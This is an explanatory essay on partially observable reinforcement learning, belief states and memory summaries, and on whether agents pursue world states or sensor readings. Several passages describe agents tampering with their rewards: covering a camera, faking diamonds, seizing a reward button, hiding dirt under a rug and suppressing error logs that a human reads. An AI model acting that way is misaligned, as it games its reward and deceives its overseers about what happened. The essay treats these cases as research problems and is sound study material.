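# Do trained agents represent hidden state well enough to have goals about the world?

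## Hidden state, beliefs and two kinds of goal

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Most agents work from partial information. A delivery robot sees the corridor in front of it but not the floor above, and a poker program sees its own cards but not its opponents'. The hidden state is the part of the environment's condition that the agent's current observation leaves out. Partial information makes it hard to say what a trained agent's goal is, because the agent could be pursuing some condition of the world or only a certain kind of sensor reading.

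Suppose engineers train an agent to keep a lamp lit. The agent sees the lamp through a camera that reports either "lit" or "dark" and is right 90% of the time, whether the lamp is lit or dark. After training, the lamp hardly ever goes out. Is the agent's goal to keep the lamp lit, or to keep the camera reporting "lit"? The first goal seems to require that something in the agent keeps track of the lamp itself, even during the one frame in ten that the camera gets wrong, while the second does not. Whether trained agents keep track of what they cannot see is an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret without a few definitions.

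### Acting without seeing the state

The usual model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for AI researchers, drawing on older work in operations research. It has six parts:

- a set of states (the lamp is lit, or it is out);
- a set of actions (press the igniter, or wait);
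- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a set of observations, an observation being what the sensors deliver at one time step ("lit" or "dark");
- a sensor model O(o | s′, a), the chance of observation o once action a has led to state s′ (0.9 for a correct frame, 0.1 for a wrong one);
- a reward function R(s, a).

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so an agent that sees the full state can ignore the past. An agent that sees only part of the state has to use the past too. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If it reacts only to its current view, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. It needs its history h = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), the sequence of observations and actions up to the present. *Recurrent networks,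 hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) therefore defines a policy as a rule that takes a history and returns an action.

Histories keep growing, and Bayes' rule offers a way to boil one down. The result is a belief state, the probability b(s) of each possible state given the history. When the agent takes action a and then observes o, the new belief is

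b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely, and the divisor makes the probabilities add up to one.

If the lamp never changes and the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that it is lit, one "lit" reading raises that belief to (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9. A second raises it to (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.988. Each "lit" frame multiplies the odds by nine and each "dark" frame divides them by nine, so a "dark" frame after these two returns the belief to 0.9, and the lamp is still very probably lit even though the camera shows it dark. If the lamp also goes out in one step out of twenty, the belief falls from 0.9 to 0.855 before the second reading, which then raises it to about 0.982.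 These calculations assume that the camera's mistakes are independent. If a smear on the lens caused the same mistake in every frame, the second reading would add no information.

Beliefs can also change while the observations stay the same. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot stands in one of four cells in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. When the robot tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The robot starts with equal belief in the three non-goal cells, tries to move east twice, and sees each time that it is not at the goal. After the first move, its belief in the first, second and fourth cells is 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After the second, it is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

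A correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it summarizes the history without losing anything needed for a stated purpose, here choosing the best action. But a good agent need not store probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues also pose a problem with two doors, where opening one reveals a tiger and brings a penalty of 100, and opening the other brings a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. If the agent starts with no information about where the tiger is, the best policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% reliable, the required difference rises to five. The agent only needs to remember a running count of this difference. However, the count determines the probability exactly, so an agent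 that keeps it has the belief state in another format.

### Goals about states, goals about observations

A world-state goal depends on the state of the environment, regardless of how it looks to the agent. Formally, it is a function R(s), and for the lamp R(lit) = 1 and R(out) = 0. An observation-level goal depends only on what the agent observes, and it has two versions that are easy to confuse. The first is a function f(o) of the current observation, with 1 for a "lit" frame and 0 for a "dark" one. The second is a function f(h) of the history, which can count frames, compare them, or take into account the agent's actions that preceded them.

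If the agent can also tape a photograph of a lit lamp over the lens, it can make the camera report "lit" every time. An agent that maximises f(o) does better with the photograph than with a real flame, earning 1 point a step instead of 0.9, because the camera misreads the real lamp one time in ten. An agent with the world-state goal gains nothing from the tape. A function of the history may or may not reward taping. It might give a point for a "lit" frame only if the agent has never taped the lens, which makes the photograph worthless even though the goal still refers only to observations and actions. It might even subtract points for an improbably long run of "lit" frames, since fifty in a row have a chance of about half a percent with an uncovered lens. Functions like these can match a goal about the lamp so closely that both kinds of goal often fit the same behaviour.

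*Rewarding DINO* (2026) offers a practical example from robotics of the difference between f(o) and f(h). It uses a vision model to turn camera images into rewards. A reward computed from a single image must be the same for two identical images, even if the underlying states differ in a way that matters to the task. The paper's remedy is a reward model that has a memory or takes the whole trajectory as input, which makes the reward a function of belief states. This problem rarely arises in the paper's tests because two cameras usually capture the whole scene.

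A world-state goal can guide action only through some estimate of the state. In a POMDP, the expected reward of action a at belief b is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this may seem strange: "the agent appears to be rewarded for merely believing" that things are going well. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the sensors and the world, so it matches the true probabilities, and the agent cannot get more reward by deceiving itself. This answer depends on the model being correct. If the agent's sensor model accounts for tape on the lens, a taped "lit" frame doesn't change its belief. If the model leaves tape out, two taped frames raise its belief that the lamp is lit from 0.5 to 0.988 even though the lamp is off. Such an agent may still have a goal about the lamp, but it is wrong about whether it has achieved that goal.

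### The apricot and the button

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), explained in Arbital's *Environmental goals* why training on sense data need not produce goals about the environment. In his example, the designers want an apricot on a plate. The agent receives a video feed and a reward, which a person sends by pressing a button when they see an apricot. As long as the person presses the button only when an apricot is on the plate, learning to get the reward means learning to put an apricot there. But the agent can get the reward without an apricot if it can make a fake one that fools the person, seize the button, or alter the link between the button and its own input.

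The article turns this into a toy problem. Variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ stands for the apricot. Early in training, the designers restrict the agent to a narrow range of actions, within which only some of the variables can change and the reward equals E₁. When they lift the restriction, other variables begin to change, and some of their values yield reward more easily, without any apricot. Yudkowsky expects ordinary training to produce an agent that makes apricots at first and later switches to the easier source of reward. He wants an agent that uses its new freedom to make apricots more effectively.

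The agent must also be able to interfere with its own camera at some point. Otherwise, some feature of the video might match E₁ perfectly, and an agent that had only learned to optimise that feature would pass.

Arbital describes the toy problem as untested. As long as the button and the apricot agree, training rewards both goals equally, so training alone gives no reason to expect one over the other. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) similarly argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent left to work out what a large reward was for may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and that no observation can refute this.

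*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) creates this kind of gap in a five-by-five grid. Four cells hold dirt. The agent can vacuum it up and carry it to a bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. One reward, which models a cheap sensor, counts the cells that do not read as dirty. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin. An agent that learns only from the sensor reward gains nothing extra by making the longer trip to the bin.

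In a research agenda for alignment, Taylor et al. (2016) compare two states of a room that give an agent the same current observations. State A contains a sandwich, while state B contains a printed picture of one in front of the camera, a rock of the right weight on the scale, and a person whom the agent has tricked into pressing the reward button. Future observations may differ, for example if the camera moves and reveals that the sandwich is only a picture. An internal description of the state that predicts later observations well will therefore tend to separate A from B, and a goal defined on that description could favour the real sandwich.

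State C is harder to distinguish from A because the agent has plugged its sensors into a virtual world that mimics A whatever the agent does next. No future observation can separate the two, so Taylor et al. suggest using past states instead. Just before the agent enters the virtual world, its situation still differs from A. If the description of its state is only allowed to change slowly, it cannot switch to that of A one step later. They present this as a plausible idea that needs formal work.

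A system could represent hidden state well and still learn the wrong goal. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, a forum essay, considers a system that learns what bridge-building is from examples, using its own model of the world as input instead of camera images. The category "situations that people labelled as bridge-building for this system" fits the examples at least as well as the category the designers had in mind. More counterexamples cannot rule it out, because such an example would have to be labelled both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building.

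### Where a network keeps its past

Designers usually leave a neural network to learn for itself what to retain from its history. A recurrent network does this with a vector of numbers, its memory state m, which it updates at every step:

mₜ = u(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A second function turns m into an output, such as the estimated value of each action. Machine-learning papers usually call m the network's "hidden state", which is confusing here because m is inside the agent and the unseen lamp is not. As Lambrechts and colleagues note, the belief update has the same form, since it computes a new belief from the old belief, the last action and the new observation. A recurrent network could therefore learn to compute beliefs, but its design does not guarantee that it will.

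A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, takes in the whole sequence at once, up to some maximum length. It computes a vector for each position in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier positions, with weights that depend on their contents. The old observations stay available, so a transformer can compute what it needs from them at each step and doesn't have to compress the past into one running summary. Its memory state is spread over the activations at every position so far.

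To find out what a memory state contains, researchers train a probe, a simple model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's activations. *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration with an agent that moved at random around a square room and saw only the cells near it. A recurrent network learned to predict the agent's future observations, and a separate classifier then learned to predict the agent's true position and orientation from the network's memory. The classifier's training signal did not flow back into the network, so training the classifier could not add this information to the memory.

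In one episode, the readout stayed spread over many cells until step 32, when the agent saw the top wall. It then shrank at once to three neighbouring cells, and to one after about 20 more steps. The memory evidently held the uncertainty as well as the location, as a belief state would. Showing that an agent's choices depend on such information requires a different kind of test.

### What a reward hypothesis assumes about the agent

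These distinctions matter when inferring a goal from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning formalises this task as finding the reward an agent is optimising, given its behaviour and a model of its environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended the method to POMDPs. The extended method assumes that the agent acts optimally and searches for a reward R(s, a) on states that would make the observed policy optimal. The analyst computes the beliefs used in this search from the model of the environment, and the procedure doesn't check whether the agent has any beliefs itself.

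The hypothesis that the lamp agent maximises R(s) implies that the agent has some internal estimate of whether the lamp is lit, one that persists through a bad frame. Researchers can look for that estimate. Failing to find it would count against the hypothesis, but finding it would not settle which goal the agent has, since an agent that wants only "lit" frames also benefits from knowing whether the lamp is lit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes this more direct approach of looking inside the agent, probing for goal-relevant representations without assuming a particular reward structure.

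Another option is to infer the beliefs as well. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, estimate an agent's reward and its changing beliefs together, allowing for an agent that partly misunderstands the task. They tried the method on a simulated forager, hoping that it would later help neuroscientists interpret brain activity. But the more an analyst has to infer, the more explanations fit the same behavior. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) are a reasonable guess in most situations. A language model's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain, and different combinations of them can predict the same behavior.

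*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives exact bounds on how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in a new environment. The result assumes that the agent is guided by a world model, meaning information inside the agent about how its environment changes and responds to actions. Whether this assumption holds for the lamp agent is in dispute.

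## Why the same behaviour can fit both kinds of goal

As long as the lamp agent's camera keeps working in the same way, we can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it pursues a lit lamp or a "lit" frame. This is because anyone who knows the sensor model can convert a reward for states of the world into a reward for histories that gives every policy the same score as the original. They can also convert a reward for observations into a reward for states.

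### From states to histories and back

Start with a world-state goal R(s). For each history h, Bayes' rule gives a belief b(s | h), and from it one can define a new reward on histories:

r(h) = Σₛ b(s | h) R(s)

This is the reward that someone who knew only the history would expect. To find how well a policy does at time t, one can average R(sₜ) over everything that might happen. One can also average over the states that fit each history, and then over the histories. Both methods give the same number:

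E[R(sₜ)] = E[ E[R(sₜ) | hₜ] ] = E[r(hₜ)]

Adding these up over time gives the same expected return, whether or not later rewards count for less. The argument depends on r being the same function for every policy. It is, because the agent chooses its actions from its history alone, so once the history is known, knowing the policy gives no further information about the state.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed building agents this way. The utility of a history is the sum of the utilities of the hidden courses of events that could have produced it, each weighted by its probability. If the utility depends on a single yes-or-no fact, the sum has two terms, and for the lamp it reduces to the probability that the lamp is lit. Hibbard gives the example of dogs that are out of sight. Hibbard is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy,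 based on a mental model formed from past observations. Hibbard stresses that such a utility function needs both the agent's actions and its observations as input, because the agent learns its model from both.

Now take an agent that cares only about the current frame, with a reward f(o). Each state s produces observation o with probability O(o | s), leaving out the last action for simplicity. Define

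R_f(s) = Σₒ O(o | s) f(o)

Averaging R_f over the states a policy reaches gives the same result as averaging f over the frames it receives, so each policy again earns the same expected return under R_f as under f. A goal f(h) that depends on several frames can also be written as a state reward, but only if the state includes a record of the history.

For the lamp agent that earns 1 for each "lit" frame, R_f is 0.9 when the lamp is lit and 0.1 when it is out, so R_f = 0.1 + 0.8 R(s). Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which policies are best, and neither does adding a constant if the agent cannot change how long the task lasts. An agent that pursues "lit" frames and an agent that pursues a lit lamp should therefore behave identically.

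### Goals that a single frame cannot express

In general, converting a reward on states into a reward on observations requires the whole history. The current frame alone is enough only if some function f satisfies Σₒ O(o | s) f(o) = R(s) for every state s. This gives one equation per state and one unknown per observation. The uncovered lamp has two states and two observations, and the solution is f("lit") = 1.125 and f("dark") = −0.125. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 when the lamp is lit and 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0 when it is unlit.

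A reward on the current observation cannot match a reward on states when two states produce the same observation but have different rewards. In the row of four cells that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, three cells look identical, including the fourth. If the goal were to stand in the fourth cell, a reward on the current observation could not express it, because the reward would have to be the same in all three. A reward on histories can express it, and after the two moves east that reward, r(h), equals the robot's belief of 0.74 that it is in the fourth cell.

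A single camera frame leaves out most of a building, so most goals about a building are like this one.

### Covering the camera

Suppose the lamp is out and the agent has one move. A repair lights the lamp with probability 0.8, so the camera reports "lit" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the agent does nothing, the lamp stays out and the camera reports "lit" only by mistake. Later the agent gains a third option, putting the photo over the lens.

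| Action | Chance that the lamp is lit | Chance of a "lit" frame |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the lamp | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cover the camera with the photo | 0 | 1 |

Repair is the better choice under both goals until the agent can cover the lens with the photo. After that, covering the lens is better if the goal is a "lit" frame, but repair is still better if the goal is a lit lamp. The formula 0.1 + 0.8 R(s) holds only while the lens is uncovered. Once the photo covers the lens, the frame is "lit" whether or not the lamp is, so no f(o) can be 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is not.

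The general conversions still work. If the state includes whether the photo is in place, the goal of a "lit" frame corresponds to a reward of 0.9 for a lit lamp with a clear lens, 0.1 for an unlit lamp with a clear lens, and 1 for any lamp behind the photo. An agent that covers its own camera can therefore count as having a goal about the world, though an odd one. A reward on histories can also match R, because the history records that the agent used the photo. The photo therefore separates two particular goals, but it does not separate all goals about states from all goals about histories.

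The photo test also separates the two goals only if the agent expects the photo to fool the camera. Suppose the agent thinks this will happen with probability p, and that otherwise the camera will keep showing an unlit lamp. Covering the camera then has an expected value of p + 0.1(1 − p), which exceeds the 0.74 for repairing the lamp only if p is above about 0.71. If covering the camera carries a penalty of more than 0.26, an agent that wants "lit" frames will repair the lamp even when it is certain that the photo would work. Declining the photo is therefore weak evidence of a goal about the lamp unless the analyst knows what the agent expects and how large the penalty is.

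In an argument that Hibbard reviews, Ring and Orseau considered an agent with access to a "delusion box", which lets it rewrite its own observations. They argued that exploration can make an agent arbitrarily close to certain that the box exists, and that an agent that maximises observed reward will then use it. Hibbard notes that their arguments are not complete proofs. Hibbard's alternative is to compute utility from a learned model. The case for this also rests on examples, and the method fails if nothing in the model matches the designer's description of what matters.

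*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a version of the photo example in a small grid. The agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, and its reward counts the diamonds in its latest view of that area. By visiting a special tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. A reward on histories removes the incentive to add fakes if the agent is rewarded only for taking one step up, then moving right, then stopping. The paper acknowledges that this is impractical, since a designer who knew the right steps could simply program them. But the example shows how much a reward on histories can express. A reward on belief states can express no more, because a belief state contains no information that isn't in the history.

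Something similar can happen when people judge an AI system by what they can see of its work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's choices between pairs of its outputs. In one example, an agent installs graphics software and can redirect error messages away from the log that a person reads. If the person sees no error message and thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, training makes hiding errors the best policy. The researchers calculated how suspicious the person must be before an honest installation becomes the better choice, and in their experiments the learned behaviour switched exactly at that point.

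This example includes both conversions. The person turns a value for states into an expected value for each log. Averaging those expected values over the logs that each course of events produces gives a value for states again. This value differs from the original because the log, unlike the agent's own history, leaves out what the agent did. The two would match if the person knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly.

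### Goals about states, observations, thoughts and actions

Observations are not the only alternative to states of the world. Xu and Hubinger, in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a forum post, add the agent's internal state to the POMDP and classify goals by what the utility function takes as input:

- environment states, as with an agent that maximises the number of paperclips in existence;
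- observations, as with an agent that would build itself a virtual reality;
- internal states, as with an agent that would put wires in its own brain;
- actions, as with "twitch-bot", which has no sensors or memory and cares only about twitching.

A utility function can take several inputs. Someone who wants the world to go well but refuses to perform certain acts cares about both states and actions.

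Xu and Hubinger argue that an agent's behaviour rarely shows which type of utility function it has. Any agent can be described as a list of what it would do for each combination of observation and internal state, and utility functions of many types can produce the same list. In their example, Alice cares about the environment and refuses to enter a perfect simulation. An analyst can still describe her as caring only about observations, by supposing that she intensely dislikes the observation of entering the simulation. If she also refuses mood-altering drugs, the analyst can describe her as caring only about internal states, by supposing that she dislikes the state of having decided to take them. The observation-based Alice resembles a lamp agent whose reward on histories deducts points for covering the lens.

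They still favour one of these descriptions, and they explain why by comparing the case to a nondeterministic automaton, an abstract machine that can follow several paths at once. A deterministic machine can always do the same job but usually needs exponentially more states, so it makes sense to call a machine nondeterministic when that gives the shorter description. By the same standard, Alice cares about the environment, because the other descriptions need special penalties to fit what Alice does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a similar argument for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. Ng and Russell, who formulated the problem in 2000, defended inferring rewards partly because a reward often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does.

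At first, this standard does not settle which goal the lamp agent has, because "maximise the time the lamp is lit" and "maximise the number of 'lit' frames" are about equally short. The observation-level description becomes longer only once the agent has passed up chances to fool the camera, because the description then needs an exception for each one. An agent that does not know it can fool its sensors never provides this evidence, since, as Xu and Hubinger point out, it acts the same under both goals. They find that simplicity does not settle the question for a thermostat either.

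The appeal to simplicity also needs a measure of complexity, and Xu and Hubinger admit in a footnote that they do not know which one to use. The choice matters because "the lamp is lit" is a short phrase in a language that has a word for lamps, but requires a theory of how lamps affect cameras in a language that describes only pixels. The shortest description of an agent's behaviour also may not match the computation that produces it. Xu and Hubinger want their types to describe how an agent models the world, so they think finding an agent's type requires looking inside it.

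They do give some cases in which behaviour rules a type out. Suppose the whole environment is one switch, and an optimal agent flips it at every step. An agent that cared only about the switch's position would put it in the preferred position and leave it there. This argument fails if the utility function changes over time, since it could favour "on" at even steps and "off" at odd ones, and their definition allows such functions.

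A commenter on the post objected more broadly that every policy is optimal under a utility function that gives everything a value of zero, so one observed course of behaviour cannot rule out any type of utility function. The commenter added that knowing all of an agent's optimal policies would reveal more. If the agent prefers one environment state to another when it is in one internal state, and reverses that preference in another internal state, its utility cannot depend on the environment alone.

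A reply accepted the objection and suggested assuming that no two courses of events have equal utility, but conceded that this probably fails for a simple utility function over world states. The assumption does fail for the lamp, because doing nothing and covering the camera both have a utility of 0.

The classification also assumes a boundary between the agent and its environment. Without one, a camera frame is a pattern of charge on a chip, and a goal about frames is a goal about one small part of the world. Xu and Hubinger themselves say this boundary is a feature of how we model the world, not of the world itself. Another commenter disagreed and cited Andrew Critch's attempt to define such boundaries by causal influence.

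### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

Inferring a reward from behaviour is hard even when the agent observes the full state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a result that Magnac and Thesmar proved in economics, about agents that choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. Even if the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ (the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before), the agent's policy determines the reward only up to an arbitrary function Φ of the state. Replacing r(s, a) with r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) leaves the policy unchanged, because the added terms cancel from one step to the next.

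Observing an agent in more varied conditions narrows down which rewards could explain its behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if an analyst can place the agent in any environment, a few well-chosen ones are enough to distinguish rewards that fit its behaviour equally well in a single environment. The exceptions are rewards that differ only by changes that never affect behaviour, such as rescaling.

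Offering the lamp agent a photo is one such experiment, and it can separate R(s) from f(o). No such experiment can separate R(s) from r(h) if the analyst recomputes the belief for each new environment, because the two then give every policy the same return. A formula for r(h) that the analyst fixes in advance can predict the wrong behaviour. For example, if engineers swapped the camera's labels and told the agent, an agent with a goal about the lamp would start to seek "dark" frames, and the old formula would predict the opposite. But the analyst could then count the announcement as an observation and write a new formula that fits.

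Partial observation causes a further loss of information about the goal. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) separates cases in which the analyst sees only part of a demonstration from cases in which the demonstrator sees only part of the world. An analyst with a blocked view can sometimes work with the visible steps alone, as Bogert and Doshi did in robotics. When the demonstrator's view is limited, the behaviour itself lacks some information about the goal. Suppose the lamp shines red or green with equal probability, whatever the agent does, and the camera cannot tell the colours apart. A reward of 1 for either colour then produces the same r(h), and therefore the same behaviour, as a reward of 2 for red and 0 for green.

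Lang and colleagues work out exactly how much information is lost when a person compares outcomes from partial observations. If the analyst knows how the person forms beliefs, the person's choices determine the value of each course of events up to a constant and what Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is the set of differences in value that some state reward could produce and that average to zero under the person's belief, whatever the person observes. In the installation example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the choices determine only an average of the two values. A system that learns from these choices could assign an arbitrarily high value to the case with suppressed errors, even with a perfect model of the person. In a similar example with different software, the ambiguity is zero, so the choices determine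 the values up to a constant.

Demonstrations depend on the same expected values as comparisons, so they cannot remove this ambiguity while the sensor stays the same. The ambiguity can also matter more than Φ because, under standard assumptions, adding Φ never changes which policy is best, while two rewards that differ only by the ambiguity can favour different policies.

The analyst's choice of states also affects which goal an agent seems to have. Choi and Kim's method covers only rewards on states and actions, so it cannot identify a goal about observations. If the analyst's only states are "lit" and "out", an agent that chooses the photo over a repair seems to prefer an unlit lamp, even though it chose to repair the lamp before the photo was available. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives precise conditions under which a wrong model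 of the demonstrator leads to wrong conclusions about the reward, and argues that no simple model fully captures how human preferences produce behaviour.

If the analyst does include the photo in the state, the recovered reward can help show which kind of goal the agent has. A goal about frames would produce a reward that no longer depends on the lamp once the photo is in place. The analyst could also glue the photo to the lens permanently, let the lamp go out, and see whether the agent still repairs the lamp when it has to give something up to do so. A goal about the current frame gives the agent no reason to make the repair, because every frame will be "lit" anyway. A goal about histories could still explain the repair, for example if it rewards pressing the igniter after the lamp has probably gone out.

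## What an agent's memory must contain to represent hidden state

Behaviour alone doesn't show what the lamp agent's goal is, so researchers look inside the agent for a record of the lamp. The record they should expect to find depends on how much of its history the agent needs to remember, which is often far less than the full belief state.

The T-maze, a standard memory task, shows that an agent can act perfectly without tracking its full state. In the version that Lambrechts and colleagues use, the agent starts at one end of a corridor, and its first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down from the junction at the far end. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of 4, bumping into a wall gives −0.1, and each step of delay multiplies later rewards by 0.98. Assume that every corridor cell looks the same and that the agent recognises the junction. A corridor of length 50 gives 102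 states before the end, 51 positions for each treasure location. If every move succeeds, an agent that applies Bayes' rule always knows which state it is in. But a perfect policy needs only two memory states, "up" and "down", because the agent can walk right until it sees the junction and then turn the way the first observation showed.

### Four ways to summarise a history

A summary saves memory by treating different histories as the same. Four kinds of summary differ in which histories they allow an agent to merge.

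| Summary | Two histories may share a summary only if they agree on | What it keeps in the T-maze |
|---|---|---|
| Belief state | the probability of every hidden state | side and position |
| Predictive state representation | the probability of all future observations, for any actions | position, and the side only if a later observation depends on it |
| Information state | the expected reward, and how the summary itself will change | side and position, but no irrelevant detail |
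| Value-only summary | the best achievable return after each action | distance to the junction, and the side once there |

Littman, Sutton and Singh, in *Predictive Representations of State*, proposed doing without hidden variables altogether. They consider experiments, each a sequence of actions together with the observations that might follow, such as "go right, see the junction". The prediction for an experiment is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. A set of experiments t₁, …, t_q forms a predictive state representation, or PSR, if their predictions determine the prediction for every other experiment t:

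P(t | h) = f_t(P(t₁ | h), …, P(t_q | h))

In one example from Littman and colleagues, a system has five states in a row. "Float" moves it one step left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The agent observes 1 if it resets when the system is already at that end, and 0 otherwise. The chance of a 1 on the next reset is 1 just after a reset, 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. Remembering a fixed number of recent steps isn't enough to work out this chance, because the last reset may have happened earlier. Two predictions are enough: the chance of a 1 from resetting now, and the chance from floating once and then resetting. They also proved that if a finite POMDP describes an environment, a PSR needs no more predictions than the smallest such POMDP has states.

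Their claim that someone who knew the outcome of every experiment would know "everything there is to know about the system" is too strong if the goal concerns hidden state. Suppose that the T-maze cue appears only once and that both arms look the same, with or without the treasure. Later observations then don't depend on which side the treasure is on, so a PSR loses the cue after the first step and the agent can only guess which way to turn at the junction. If the agent can see the treasure on arrival, the prediction for "walk to the junction, turn up, see the treasure" preserves this information.

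Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, proved that the predictions in a predictive state representation (PSR) do not always determine the expected reward. In their example, an agent in a corridor of five cells earns rewards for picking up a load at one end and dropping it at the other. The agent cannot observe whether it is carrying a load, and carrying one does not change anything it will see later, so five predictions cover all future observations even though there are ten states. The closest reward that a linear function of those predictions can express is the average over carrying and not carrying. An agent could earn this averaged reward without ever moving a load across the corridor. Baisero and Amato address this by adding predictions of reward to the representation.

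An information state includes reward from the start. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a summary z of the history that meets two conditions for every action a:

E[R | h, a] = E[R | z, a]

P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a)

The summary must predict the expected reward and the probabilities of its own next value, z′, as accurately as the whole history does. In the T-maze, a summary made of the side and the current view can't predict its own next value this well, because whether the next view is the junction depends on how far the agent has walked. Replacing the view with the agent's position solves this. If a light flickers at random on the corridor wall, the belief state has to include the light and a PSR has to predict it, but an information state can leave it out.

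The belief state is one information state among several. Subramanian and colleagues describe a machine whose wear is hidden until someone inspects it. Its condition after the last inspection or repair, together with the time since then, forms an information state. An agent can store these two facts without knowing how fast the machine wears, but it would need to know that to compute a belief.

A summary can be smaller still if it only has to give the right values. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) discusses summaries in which two histories may be merged only if Q*(h, a) = Q*(h′, a) for every action a, where Q* is the expected return from taking action a and then acting optimally. In the T-maze corridor, a summary can meet this condition without including the cue. Ten steps short of the junction, walking right has the same value whether the treasure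 is up or down, since an optimal agent will turn the right way in either case. The values differ only at the junction. A transformer could leave the side out of its summary until then because it can look back at the first observation, but a recurrent network has to carry the cue through the whole corridor.

Ni and colleagues show that a summary is always an information state if it predicts observations and reward and updates step by step, as a belief state does. An information state always gives the right values. Neither statement holds in reverse. Recurrent networks trained on reward usually only have to give the right values, which small networks can do without full beliefs. But a memory that gives the right values and also predicts its own next state determines the expected reward too, which equals Q*(h, a) minus the discounted value expected at the next step.

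*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to an agent's model of its environment. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns each state a value, a Bellman update computes, for each state, the expected reward under π plus the discounted v of the next state. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), the appeal of this is that a model can ignore whatever is unrelated to the task.

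Grimm and colleagues state their principle for agents that see the full state. A model that satisfies it can be inadequate for an agent that has to remember part of the state, as the T-maze shows. Suppose the only function in the set is the optimal value, which is the same for both sides of the treasure. A false model in which the treasure jumps to a random side at every step then gives the same updates as the true one. An agent that sees the treasure's side at every step can plan equally well with the false model, but an agent that has to remember the side and uses this model to update its belief forgets the cue after one step. Adding the value of the policy "always turn up" to the set rules out the false model, because that value depends on the side. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true one remains.

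### How much is enough for a goal

An agent that pursues R(s) doesn't need to know everything about the state. Its memory has to distinguish two histories whenever they differ in the expected R of some plan that the agent must choose between. In symbols, if m(h) = m(h′), then

E[R | h, plan] = E[R | h′, plan]

for each of those plans. It is not enough to compare the expected R at the present moment. In the T-maze corridor this is zero after either cue, but the plan "walk to the junction and turn up" leads to the treasure after one cue and misses it after the other.

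Whether an agent represents hidden state well enough therefore depends on its goal. An agent whose goal is to reach the treasure needs to remember which side the treasure is on. If its goal is instead to stop exactly halfway along the corridor, it needs to track its position and can forget the side. The lamp agent's memory has to track the probability that the lamp is lit, but not the flame's brightness.

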